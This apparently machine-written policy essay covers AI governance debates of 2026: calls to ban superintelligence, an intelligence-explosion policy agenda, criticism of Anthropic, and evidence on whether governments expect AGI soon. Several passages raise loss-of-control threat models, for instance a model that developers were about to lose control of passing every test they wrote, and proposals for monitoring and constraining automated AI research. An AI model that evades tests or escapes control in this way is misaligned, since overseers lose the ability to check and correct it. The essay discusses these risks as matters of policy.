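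Governments may not have the capacity to act when the warning comes. Winter and Bullock say that institutions take years to build, which may be too long if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. They also report that almost everyone, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration, has endorsed more government testing of AI, yet Washington has treated bills to establish it as only statements of position. If governments will not fund a measure with such broad support, an opponent of waiting can fairly doubt that they would impose a costly one in a crisis.

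Winter and Bullock's own evidence about Congress makes the difficulty worse. They argue that a law blocking state regulation would be hard to reverse because Congress passes so few laws, only 27 in 2023. That is a good reason not to lock in a bad rule, but also a reason to doubt that Congress would pass a good one soon after a warning.

Defenders of waiting can reply that strict rules need the same capacity, so hiring expert examiners is the first step in either case. Winter and Bullock add that in April 2026 neither a treaty banning frontier AI nor a moratorium on data centers had a realistic chance of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. If strict action is unavailable, the choice is between building capacity and doing nothing, and building capacity is clearly better. This is a strong reply to people who oppose small steps because they want large ones, but it does not show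 that small steps are enough.

Governments could also raise q by making part of the decision in advance. Winter and Bullock suggest if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs. Under one such rule, for instance, once any model can complete a certain attack on a test network without help, developers would need approval to release models of that kind. Legislators would debate the rule before the emergency, and companies would know what to expect.

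Choosing the triggering event is difficult, because a trigger written today could miss the real danger for the same reason as any other detailed rule. An agency could revise the trigger faster than Congress could, but the Supreme Court has recently limited how much authority Congress may delegate to agencies. The method suits hacking better than loss of control. Researchers can already test whether a model can break into a network, but a model that its developers were about to lose control of might pass every test they had thought to write.

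## The view that the response falls dangerously short

Some people want governments to act strongly now because a clear warning may not come in time. They object that fines and lawsuits punish a company only after something has gone wrong, which is no use against an accident that humanity does not survive. They also argue that an audit helps only if somebody who reads it can stop the model, and that neither the state transparency laws nor the White House accord gives anyone that power.

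Andrea Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that the June order and the export controls on Anthropic treated AI as a very good cyberweapon. Testing a weapon and keeping it from foreigners makes sense because it matters who holds it. But superintelligence, Miotti argues, would pursue its own objectives and be dangerous whoever built it. Miotti adds that developers do not understand how their systems work inside, and that even if one company learned to control its system, a competitor could go ahead without doing so.

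In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defense think tank RUSI, former British defense secretary Des Browne compares developing superintelligent AI with the first nuclear test. Some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they did the calculations and found this extraordinarily unlikely. Browne writes that AI scientists, by contrast, see no technical means of controlling a system smarter than people. This does not show that the risk is large, but not knowing its size is a poor reason to go ahead.

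People who accept this argument disagree about the remedy. Some want governments to ban superintelligence, or at least halt work toward it. Others doubt that governments can count on preventing it and want them to prepare for a wide range of problems at once.

### Prohibition and pause

In the fall of 2025, more than 800 prominent people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public consents and scientists agree that developers can build it safely. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, soon reported 50,000 signatures.

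Under Miotti's plan, the United States would first ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty. Each member would police its own territory. Members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against countries outside the treaty. They could check compliance because advanced AI needs a large industrial base. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Data centers for training use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

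Those images show that a data center exists, but not whether its chips are training a forbidden system or answering questions from customers. A treaty would therefore also need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside the buildings. Miotti thinks the opportunity may pass within a few years, as better algorithms and smaller chips make development easier to hide. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (TIME, September 2026), he urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

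That month Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On September 23 he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas presented a bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe its main provisions:

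- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Developers must pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet department has written safety rules.
- After the pause, they must submit plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release.
- Individuals who break the rules face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty".

The bill combines the top three rungs of the ladder. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle, supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found, and work with the State Department on international agreements.

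The sponsors define superintelligence much more broadly than usual, covering systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI. On the day Sanders announced the legislation, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said might already qualify as AGI.

The bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors credit current models with that capacity in their own press release. The article, from a libertarian magazine, also objects that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A ban on possessing existing models goes well beyond a pause, though supporters of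 a pause may welcome a broad rule. The department could in principle supervise companies as they remove dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to see how a company could remove a model's ability to do AI research without also making it bad at programming.

Britain has a similar campaign. In *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, Stan (2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill, and that the government had called a ban the wrong approach.

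Advocates of restraint also differ over where to stop and for how long. Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, would stop short of AGI. The AI Futures Project thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, and in July 2026 it proposed a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

### Preparing for many problems at once

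MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not everything depends on alignment. Many people who expect superintelligence think that humanity will either fail to align it and lose everything, or succeed and then let it solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges" that this view leaves out: a small group might use AI to seize power, countries might race to claim resources in space, and people might create digital beings that deserve moral consideration without having rules for how to treat them.

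They argue that society cannot always leave these problems to a future AI, because some will arrive before any AI can solve them and some opportunities will disappear early. For instance, rival countries might agree to share the gains from AI while nobody knows who will lead, but refuse once one of them is clearly ahead. A ban on superintelligence would not prevent all of these problems, since a group could attempt a coup with much weaker AI.

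In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues propose a policy agenda in response to a similar concern. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

The central quantity in their argument is *r*, the return to research effort. Roughly, it is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger research workforce. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than this workforce, and progress slows. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long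 as the one before, so with *r* at 1.5 each doubling takes about 21 percent less time than the last.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and no other constraint slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Other constraints may well slow it, however. The limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion will not happen if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow, and researchers do not know whether they do.

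AI companies hold much of the missing evidence, so Chan and colleagues make visibility their first priority. Companies would report to governments and outside auditors how much of their research AI performs, how fast it is progressing and how people oversee it. Independent evaluators might examine a model before the company uses it internally, or work permanently inside the company, as resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission do at power plants. Most current rules focus on public release, and these measures would address that gap.

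Their next priority is to be able to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could limit how fast capabilities increase, or require companies to run automated research on isolated networks. Data center operators could prepare to pause particular workloads. Engineers would build tools to verify that companies and countries keep to any agreed pace. Governments would also prepare society to adapt, with emergency plans, medical defenses against engineered viruses, and safeguards against officials who might abuse AI.

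Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare all this in advance because an intelligence explosion would happen too fast for normal policymaking. But they mostly say that policymakers should "consider" the measures, and they do not say at what level a limit on capabilities would apply. They probably could not have agreed on a level, since the group includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why large fears produce small requests

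The policies proposed in a 2024 opinion article in TIME are modest compared with the danger it describes. The article cites Senate testimony by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that many leading figures in AI think AGI could cause human extinction. It proposes government access to information about the most powerful systems and security rules against theft, and calls these "light-touch measures" that would make sense even without AGI.

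Like Lindblom's small steps, such measures can win votes from people who disagree about the danger, and their supporters will not look foolish if AGI comes late. But modest requests can also weaken the warning, because a listener may reasonably wonder whether people who warn of possible extinction and ask for paperwork believe what they say.

The most obvious reason for modest policy is feasibility. Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that the Republican-controlled Congress was struggling to agree even on much weaker AI rules when the Sanders bill appeared. Another reason is that people can fully believe the warnings about AI and still oppose a law that could send a programmer to prison under a definition that covers ordinary products.

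Speaking up can also bring retaliation. In the filing for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety might provoke "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, but Anthropic had already lost the use of two models because of a government letter.

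### Asking for what can pass or for what is necessary

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, asked Trump and Xi Jinping for an enforceable deal to end the AI race. Three weeks later, he praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban, calling instead for "a more measured approach". Amodei likewise defended early transparency laws as the most that politics allowed.

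ControlAI takes the opposite approach, briefing lawmakers and the public directly on the risk of extinction and asking for a ban on superintelligence. Miotti explained this strategy in the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. Connor Leahy, now the group's US director, told Canadian legislators that the most important thing was to stop superintelligence completely. In his testimony, on openparliament.ca, he said that just acknowledging the risk would help to stigmatize the work and open negotiations. On this view, politicians learn what is at stake partly from what people ask them for, so larger measures will never become feasible if everyone asks only for what already seems feasible.

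Modest proposals have been more likely to become law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency rules, but California's governor vetoed the more demanding SB 1047, and no country has enacted the ban that ControlAI wants. Demanding proposals have gained supporters, and Miotti counted more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who had warned of the danger and called for binding limits. But signing a letter carries little risk for a politician, and the British government still refused to set such limits.

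In November Casar tried something in between, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that he thought might attract Republicans. The original bill may have succeeded in making a narrower rule look moderate, or Casar may have accepted that it could not pass. The timing does not settle which, because a new METR estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing appeared the day before he first called for the ban. The attack on Hugging Face in July had also changed the debate, independently of anyone's lobbying strategy. The available evidence shows that small laws pass more easily, but not whether asking for them makes large ones more or less likely.

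The two strategies can also conflict when a government offers a small measure instead of a large one. World leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in September. Afterward, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and capacity-building but wrote that the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

### The charge against Anthropic

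On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". By November 24 more than 1,000 people had signed, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

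*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the center's three allegations: that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories disagree about AI. Miotti signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Someone can sign because they believe Anthropic's warnings and think it ignores them, or because they think Anthropic uses false warnings to gain power. The thousand signatures are therefore good evidence that the signatories distrust Anthropic, but weak evidence that they support any particular law.

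Amodei answers that abstaining would not make the world safe. He has written that if careful developers do not build AI, humanity either loses the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and that Anthropic seeks a "middle way". At Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, he promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and not to give in to business or political pressure. In September, a spokesperson told City AM that the company had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

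Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model until at least January is better evidence of caution than its promises, because delay is expensive. But that commitment depends on a few people with a lot of money at stake. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that each of the seven co-founders held shares worth more than $20 billion. A trust meant to protect the company's mission appoints four of the seven directors, but the co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them.

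The allegation about lobbying matters most. A company that says it cannot stop alone because its rivals would continue should want a law that stops them all. Anthropic has asked since June for a government power to block dangerous releases, and Amodei now wants speed limits, which fits his argument. If the company also worked to weaken bills that would have bound its rivals too, its defense would be much less convincing.

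### Rival states, lost benefits and state power

Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If only careful countries paused, a careless one could take the lead. Miotti replies that no government has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. His argument is persuasive only to leaders who believe superintelligence would do that. Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which suggests he sees it as a weapon he could control.

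Miotti also points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite many predictions that cooperation would fail. Non-proliferation slowed the spread of the bomb, but India, Pakistan and North Korea still built one. The world has survived a few extra nuclear powers, but on Miotti's own account it might not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence would have to work considerably better than non-proliferation has. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who has drafted a treaty proposal, writes that AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies build it, whereas governments own the weapons, and in that its dangerous abilities are closely tied to its useful ones.

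Delay would also mean more deaths if AI can find cures. This loss is easy to underestimate, since people who die waiting never get the benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 20 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, counting only those alive now. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who fears superintelligence will readily believe that a worldwide pause would do this, but a pause in one country might lower the risk by less, or even raise it.

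Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation worries more about who would hold the power. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he objects to the 2025 call because nobody can prove superintelligence safe without building it. A ban that ends when scientists are satisfied that superintelligence is safe would therefore need an approved place to build it, presumably under a group of governments that already control armies and police. Ball considers this the worst way to build it. His objection does not apply to a permanent ban like the one Sanders wants, which would need no such place.

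A permanent ban still requires officials with the power to inspect and punish. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already ban chemical weapons and regulate countless other things, so one more prohibition would add little to their power. That seems right about the size of the state, but it does less to answer the worry about favoritism. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except the one it prefers.

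### What to do if the prediction is right

In Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, the journalist Timothy Lee responds to an interview with Ben Buchanan, a former Biden White House adviser who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade and wants policymakers to take that seriously. Lee raises the more basic question of what taking it seriously would mean. Even an official who fully accepted the AI Futures Project's dates would hear from Amodei that a full pause helps authoritarian states, and from Miotti that anything short of a ban is reckless.

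Since then, advocates have written a bill, outlined a treaty and drawn up a long policy agenda, but governments still do not know which proposals would work. Reporting requirements for automated research are easy to defend because the figures would be useful whether progress accelerates sharply or stalls. Limits on capability are harder to defend because somebody has to choose the limit. The Sanders bill leaves the safety rules to a department that does not yet exist, which suggests that its sponsors do not know what those rules should be either.

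Lee's difficulty is smaller for a ban than for regulation, because a government can forbid superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe. But it still has to define what it is forbidding. A definition broad enough to stop development in time may cover products that millions of people already use, and a narrower one may not apply until superintelligence exists.

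## Whether governments expect AGI soon

A government has to define superintelligence before it can ban it, and officials will work on a definition only if they think someone may build it soon. A few senior officials in Washington and Brussels have talked as if they think this could happen. But official economic forecasts do not assume it will, and governments that have accepted large costs over AI have mostly done so to beat rival countries.

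Speeches are the easiest evidence to find of whether a government expects AGI soon, but they are the least reliable, because a minister can predict anything without committing to anything. Forecasts and contingency plans are better evidence because other people have to rely on them. The best evidence would be a decision that requires a government to give something up and makes little sense unless AGI is close, but such decisions are rare.

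### Washington before September 2026

In September 2024 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee that AI company insiders and policymakers talked about AGI differently. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) describes policy conversations that often treated AGI as "either a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", while the companies treated it as a serious goal. Many people at the companies thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought within one to three. Toner had worked in Washington policy since 2019 and had sat on OpenAI's board, so she could compare the two groups better than most, but she was giving her impression, not survey results. She added that Congress did not need a perfect definition of AGI, because companies were visibly spending billions of dollars on machines that could do more and more human work.

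At least one White House official already agreed with the insiders. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in March 2025 that the administration had been preparing for something it expected only after Biden left the White House, when its successors would be in charge. Klein complains in an excerpt from the interview, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, that people predict perhaps the most transformative technology in history within two or three years, but then cannot say what to do about it.

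A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion also titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, concluded that the government clearly did not know. The commenter argued that anyone who took the companies at their word would nationalize them or ban their work, if only because the companies say they will upend the balance of power. This argument assumes that officials knew of a drastic measure that would help and could have got it through Congress. Buchanan may have believed everything he said and still had no such measure to propose. Mild action may also have a simpler explanation, since his remark about timing suggests that he expected someone else to have to deal with the problem.

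The Trump administration at first rejected the idea that AGI was near. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the post, which said these narratives had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind. Sacks argued that the leading models instead had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were becoming more specialized. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes that he acknowledged this could change. His evidence was a reason to doubt that a single model would pull far ahead, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AGI was near, since five companies could all reach it within a few months of each other.

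His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, which quotes him, objects that officials made policy as though AGI were decades away when they had shown at most that it would not arrive almost immediately. That criticism seems fair, since even most people with short forecasts expected a year and a half without AGI.

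In early 2026, the US government still publicly emphasized the opportunities of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, reminded an audience in New Delhi that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

Some officials changed their tone when they learned what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. About a week before its limited release in April, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft about cyberattacks, according to a CNBC report relayed by *Axios* (2026). Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve also met the chief executives of large banks. Later that month, Bessent told the *Wall Street Journal* that it would take "a year, maybe 18 months" before AI defines our lives across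 the board, in an interview excerpted in *U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent On A.I* (2026). He was talking about AI's place in daily life, however, and AI well short of AGI could meet that description.

Bessent's later conduct makes him the cabinet member most likely to expect AGI soon. In *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in May that he was privately alarmed at how slowly policy was moving and thought a senior White House cyber official was too slow. Private alarm is better evidence of his views than a speech, because it wins no votes and annoys colleagues. But a month later he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to an article on the website of Senator Jim Banks (2026). He may have worried about hackers and China without having any view on AGI.

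The Trump administration did not have a single view. In *Trump's AI Agenda Collides With Reality*, Schwartz describes how staff turnover, turf battles and conflicting views disrupted its original plan to leave the industry alone. Between August 2025 and May 2026, one adviser said the predictions of rapid progress had failed, while a cabinet secretary complained that nobody was moving fast enough.

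### Belief or branding

President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", but the details suggest he was not announcing that he expected machines to surpass people. The September order applies the new name to whatever American law already defined as AI, according to Stanciuc, so it changed no system's legal status. Trump had complained to the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his social media followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". They cast more than 50,000 votes, 65 percent of them for "super", and the order cites no other consultation.

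*Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's description of the change as an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in. This reading is more plausible than taking the new name as a sign that the government expects superintelligence. Someone who believed in superintelligence in the researchers' sense would need a word to distinguish it from the AI already on people's phones, but the order uses the same word for both.

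*Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Trump, in his speech to the United Nations, rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who now say that "AI is going to kill us all" to people who had said that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. The UN report he apparently had in mind did not say that. He also said in the speech that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Together, these remarks suggest that he thinks AI is enormously powerful but not dangerous to the country that has it. This position is coherent, and it differs from both Sacks's doubts about takeoff and the AI safety movement's fears.

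The administration later broadened its interest. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the new Super Intelligence Force would consult consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The force's first assignment, the report on AI risk, is better evidence of concern than the force's name because somebody had to ask for the report, but it does not commit anyone to a date for AGI's arrival.

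### Britain, the EU and China

The most explicit official forecast came from Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. When researchers asked what this was based on, the Commission cited, among other things, public remarks by Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The forecast therefore added little independent evidence to the companies' own predictions. Six months later the Commission proposed its delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which would be a strange choice if it expected AI to approach human reasoning the next year.

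Fisher and Severini find that political leaders often defer in this way. Their example is António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who responded to a public warning about extinction in June 2023 by saying that scientists and experts had called on the world to act. Experts were in fact divided. Leaders need technical advice, but a politician who repeats an executive's forecast does not add a second, independent opinion.

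European leaders at the United Nations in September 2026 stressed AI's importance but were vague about timing. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, called it "the most consequential technology in the history of mankind", according to Borenstein. Emmanuel Macron talked mainly about protecting children. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" and said that "AI for good" would be the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. These statements are consistent with expecting AGI by 2028, but also with expecting only modest improvements in AI.

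In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, AI disappoints. In another, called "AI on a 'knife edge'", systems become capable enough that people debate whether they are AGI. Officials gave neither scenario a probability. The scenarios show that the British government considered AGI by 2030 plausible enough to think about, well before the evidence of 2026, but not that it was preparing for it.

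Chinese statements are harder to interpret because a key term is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators usually render as "artificial general intelligence". The phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many subjects. Xi Jinping has since spoken of unprecedented opportunities and risks. China's concrete targets concern adoption. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Planners who set such targets are treating AI roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would, as something that spreads through an economy over years.

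### Asking officials, and reading them

Asking officials privately what they expect would be better, but good surveys are scarce. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They asked about AI's likely effects and whether the officials supported particular regulations. The officials worried about surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. These results are weak evidence of whether governments expect AGI soon, because local officials do not regulate frontier models and the answers are three years old.

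People sometimes use surveys of researchers when they lack direct evidence of what governments expect. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. He asks why policymakers act as if they believe otherwise. The survey shows that researchers disagree with the companies, but it did not ask policymakers, and Salvaggio's main evidence about officials is the Buchanan interview.

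Another method is to score what governments publish. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, did this for Africa. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies of 13 countries and the Union. They scored each by hand for tone, emphasis on development and attention to safety, and judged how detailed the strategies were.

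All 13 national strategies scored high on development. Nigeria ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Attention to safety varied much more:

| Attention to safety in the national strategy | Countries |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

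Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments give comparatively little attention to AI safety. Judging by their own scores, this is too strong for Morocco and for Nigeria, whose strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks. They have better support for their narrower finding that when these governments discuss safety, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. The governments say very little about increasingly capable frontier systems or who will control them.

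A government's speeches and plans can also score very differently. Ethiopia's strategy rates medium to high on safety, but its leaders' public statements rate low, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Actual policy could be closer to either, since strategies often promise more than ministries can carry out. The scores are based on two readers' judgments of a small set of documents, and the readers had to exclude some others because of language.

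One explanation is that governments short of schools and electricity have more urgent needs than AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan think this is only part of the explanation, because disinformation and surveillance are already harming people in African countries, and because technology companies help decide which problems governments discuss. Neither explanation requires governments to have a view about AGI. A government with no frontier AI developer in its country cannot license or slow one, so it has little reason to say when it expects AGI, even if it has thought carefully about the question.

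### What official forecasts assume

Treasuries and central banks have to make numerical economic forecasts. In November 2025, while AI companies were predicting the largest productivity boom in history, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) lowered its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1 percent a year. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with its official projections, expected American output to grow by a little under 2 percent a year over the next decade, with only a small allowance for AI.

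The companies' numbers are of a different kind. In May 2025 Amodei described to Axios a possible future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year and a fifth of people have no job. Growth compounds, so the difference over ten years is larger than it looks:

- At 2 percent a year, output is multiplied by 1.02^10, or about 1.22.
- At 10 percent a year, it is multiplied by 1.10^10, or about 2.59.

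If the economy grew by 10 percent a year, it would be more than twice as large in 2036 as the CBO projects. The CBO expects federal debt of about 120 percent of output that year, and the same debt would be about 57 percent of output in the larger economy. The real figure would differ because interest rates and tax revenue would change too, but a Congress that expected such growth would have little reason to argue about pensions.

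Official employment projections also don't forecast major disruption. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in August 2025 that the country would add 5.2 million jobs between 2024 and 2034, and that employment of software developers would grow by roughly 15 percent. By contrast, the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

Forecasters have reasons for this caution. The Bureau points out that new technologies have usually changed employment gradually, as firms reorganize around them. The OBR made its cut after years of predicting a recovery in British productivity that did not come. Overestimating growth is also riskier for a government than underestimating it, because a government that spends the proceeds of a boom that never comes must borrow or cut services, while an unexpected boom leaves it with a surplus.

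There is a further reason not to treat these forecasts as statements of disbelief. The CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Suppose its economists thought there was a 20 percent chance of a decade at 10 percent growth and an 80 percent chance of a decade at 2 percent. The middle outcome would still be 2 percent, and that is what they would publish. An average would look very different:

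0.8 × 1.22 + 0.2 × 2.59 ≈ 1.49,

which corresponds to growth of about 4.1 percent a year. So an official forecast of 2 percent is good evidence that its makers think an AI boom is less likely than not. It is compatible with thinking the chance is one in five, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for AGI by 2039.

A one-in-five chance would justify a second set of projections, but those are hard to find. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas came close in June 2025, when they charted American output per person if AI raised its growth rate from 1.9 to 2.1 percent for ten years. They added lines for a benign singularity and for human extinction, but saw little evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. The chart was a brief illustration from a regional bank, and no budget depended on it.

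Sarma and colleagues think that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because of how forecasters present them. An official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does not learn whether any policy would change that chance. They recommend tying plans to observable triggers, such as AI that can finish multiweek software projects without help. A government that had adopted this trigger would already be checking its plans, because AI may reach it soon. METR's longest time horizon in November 2026 was 27 hours, and two working weeks are 80 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach 80 hours around May 2027, at least for the kinds of tasks METR uses and with success half the time.

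### A race for national power

Perhaps governments are already responding on the scale the predictions call for, and people miss it because they look only at safety rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the US government under both Biden and Trump acted as "chief enabler" in a race to AGI, using investment, executive power and deliberate inaction to push American companies ahead.

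Official American texts support the idea of a race. A January 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025) made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together government supercomputers and scientific data. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order that created it, places the country in "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. Even the June 2026 order on testing models (Federal Register, 2026) promises to enhance "our global AI dominance" along with national security.

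Governments rarely mention AGI in their AI policies. Vandenbroeck notes that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 may avoid mentioning it, although a bipartisan congressional commission had called in 2024 for a Manhattan Project-level effort to reach AGI first. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, Kratsios summarized the plan for a House committee as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. These policies would make sense for a country that expected AI to be as important as, say, the semiconductor industry.

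Trump has spent political capital on AI. In December 2025, Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI* quoted the founders of Axios as saying, "If AI were a political candidate, it would be getting clobbered." Trump had nevertheless just signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his order against state AI laws, though he and Sacks had quietly scaled it back first. He must think AI is valuable if he accepts unpopularity for it, but he may also be thinking of the stock market or campaign donors.

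Export controls are the strongest evidence of a serious response, because they cost American companies sales. The Biden administration first restricted advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese laboratories kept using Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. On November 19, 2026, a new rule closed this large gap by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported that one of these laboratories, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to Nvidia chips abroad.

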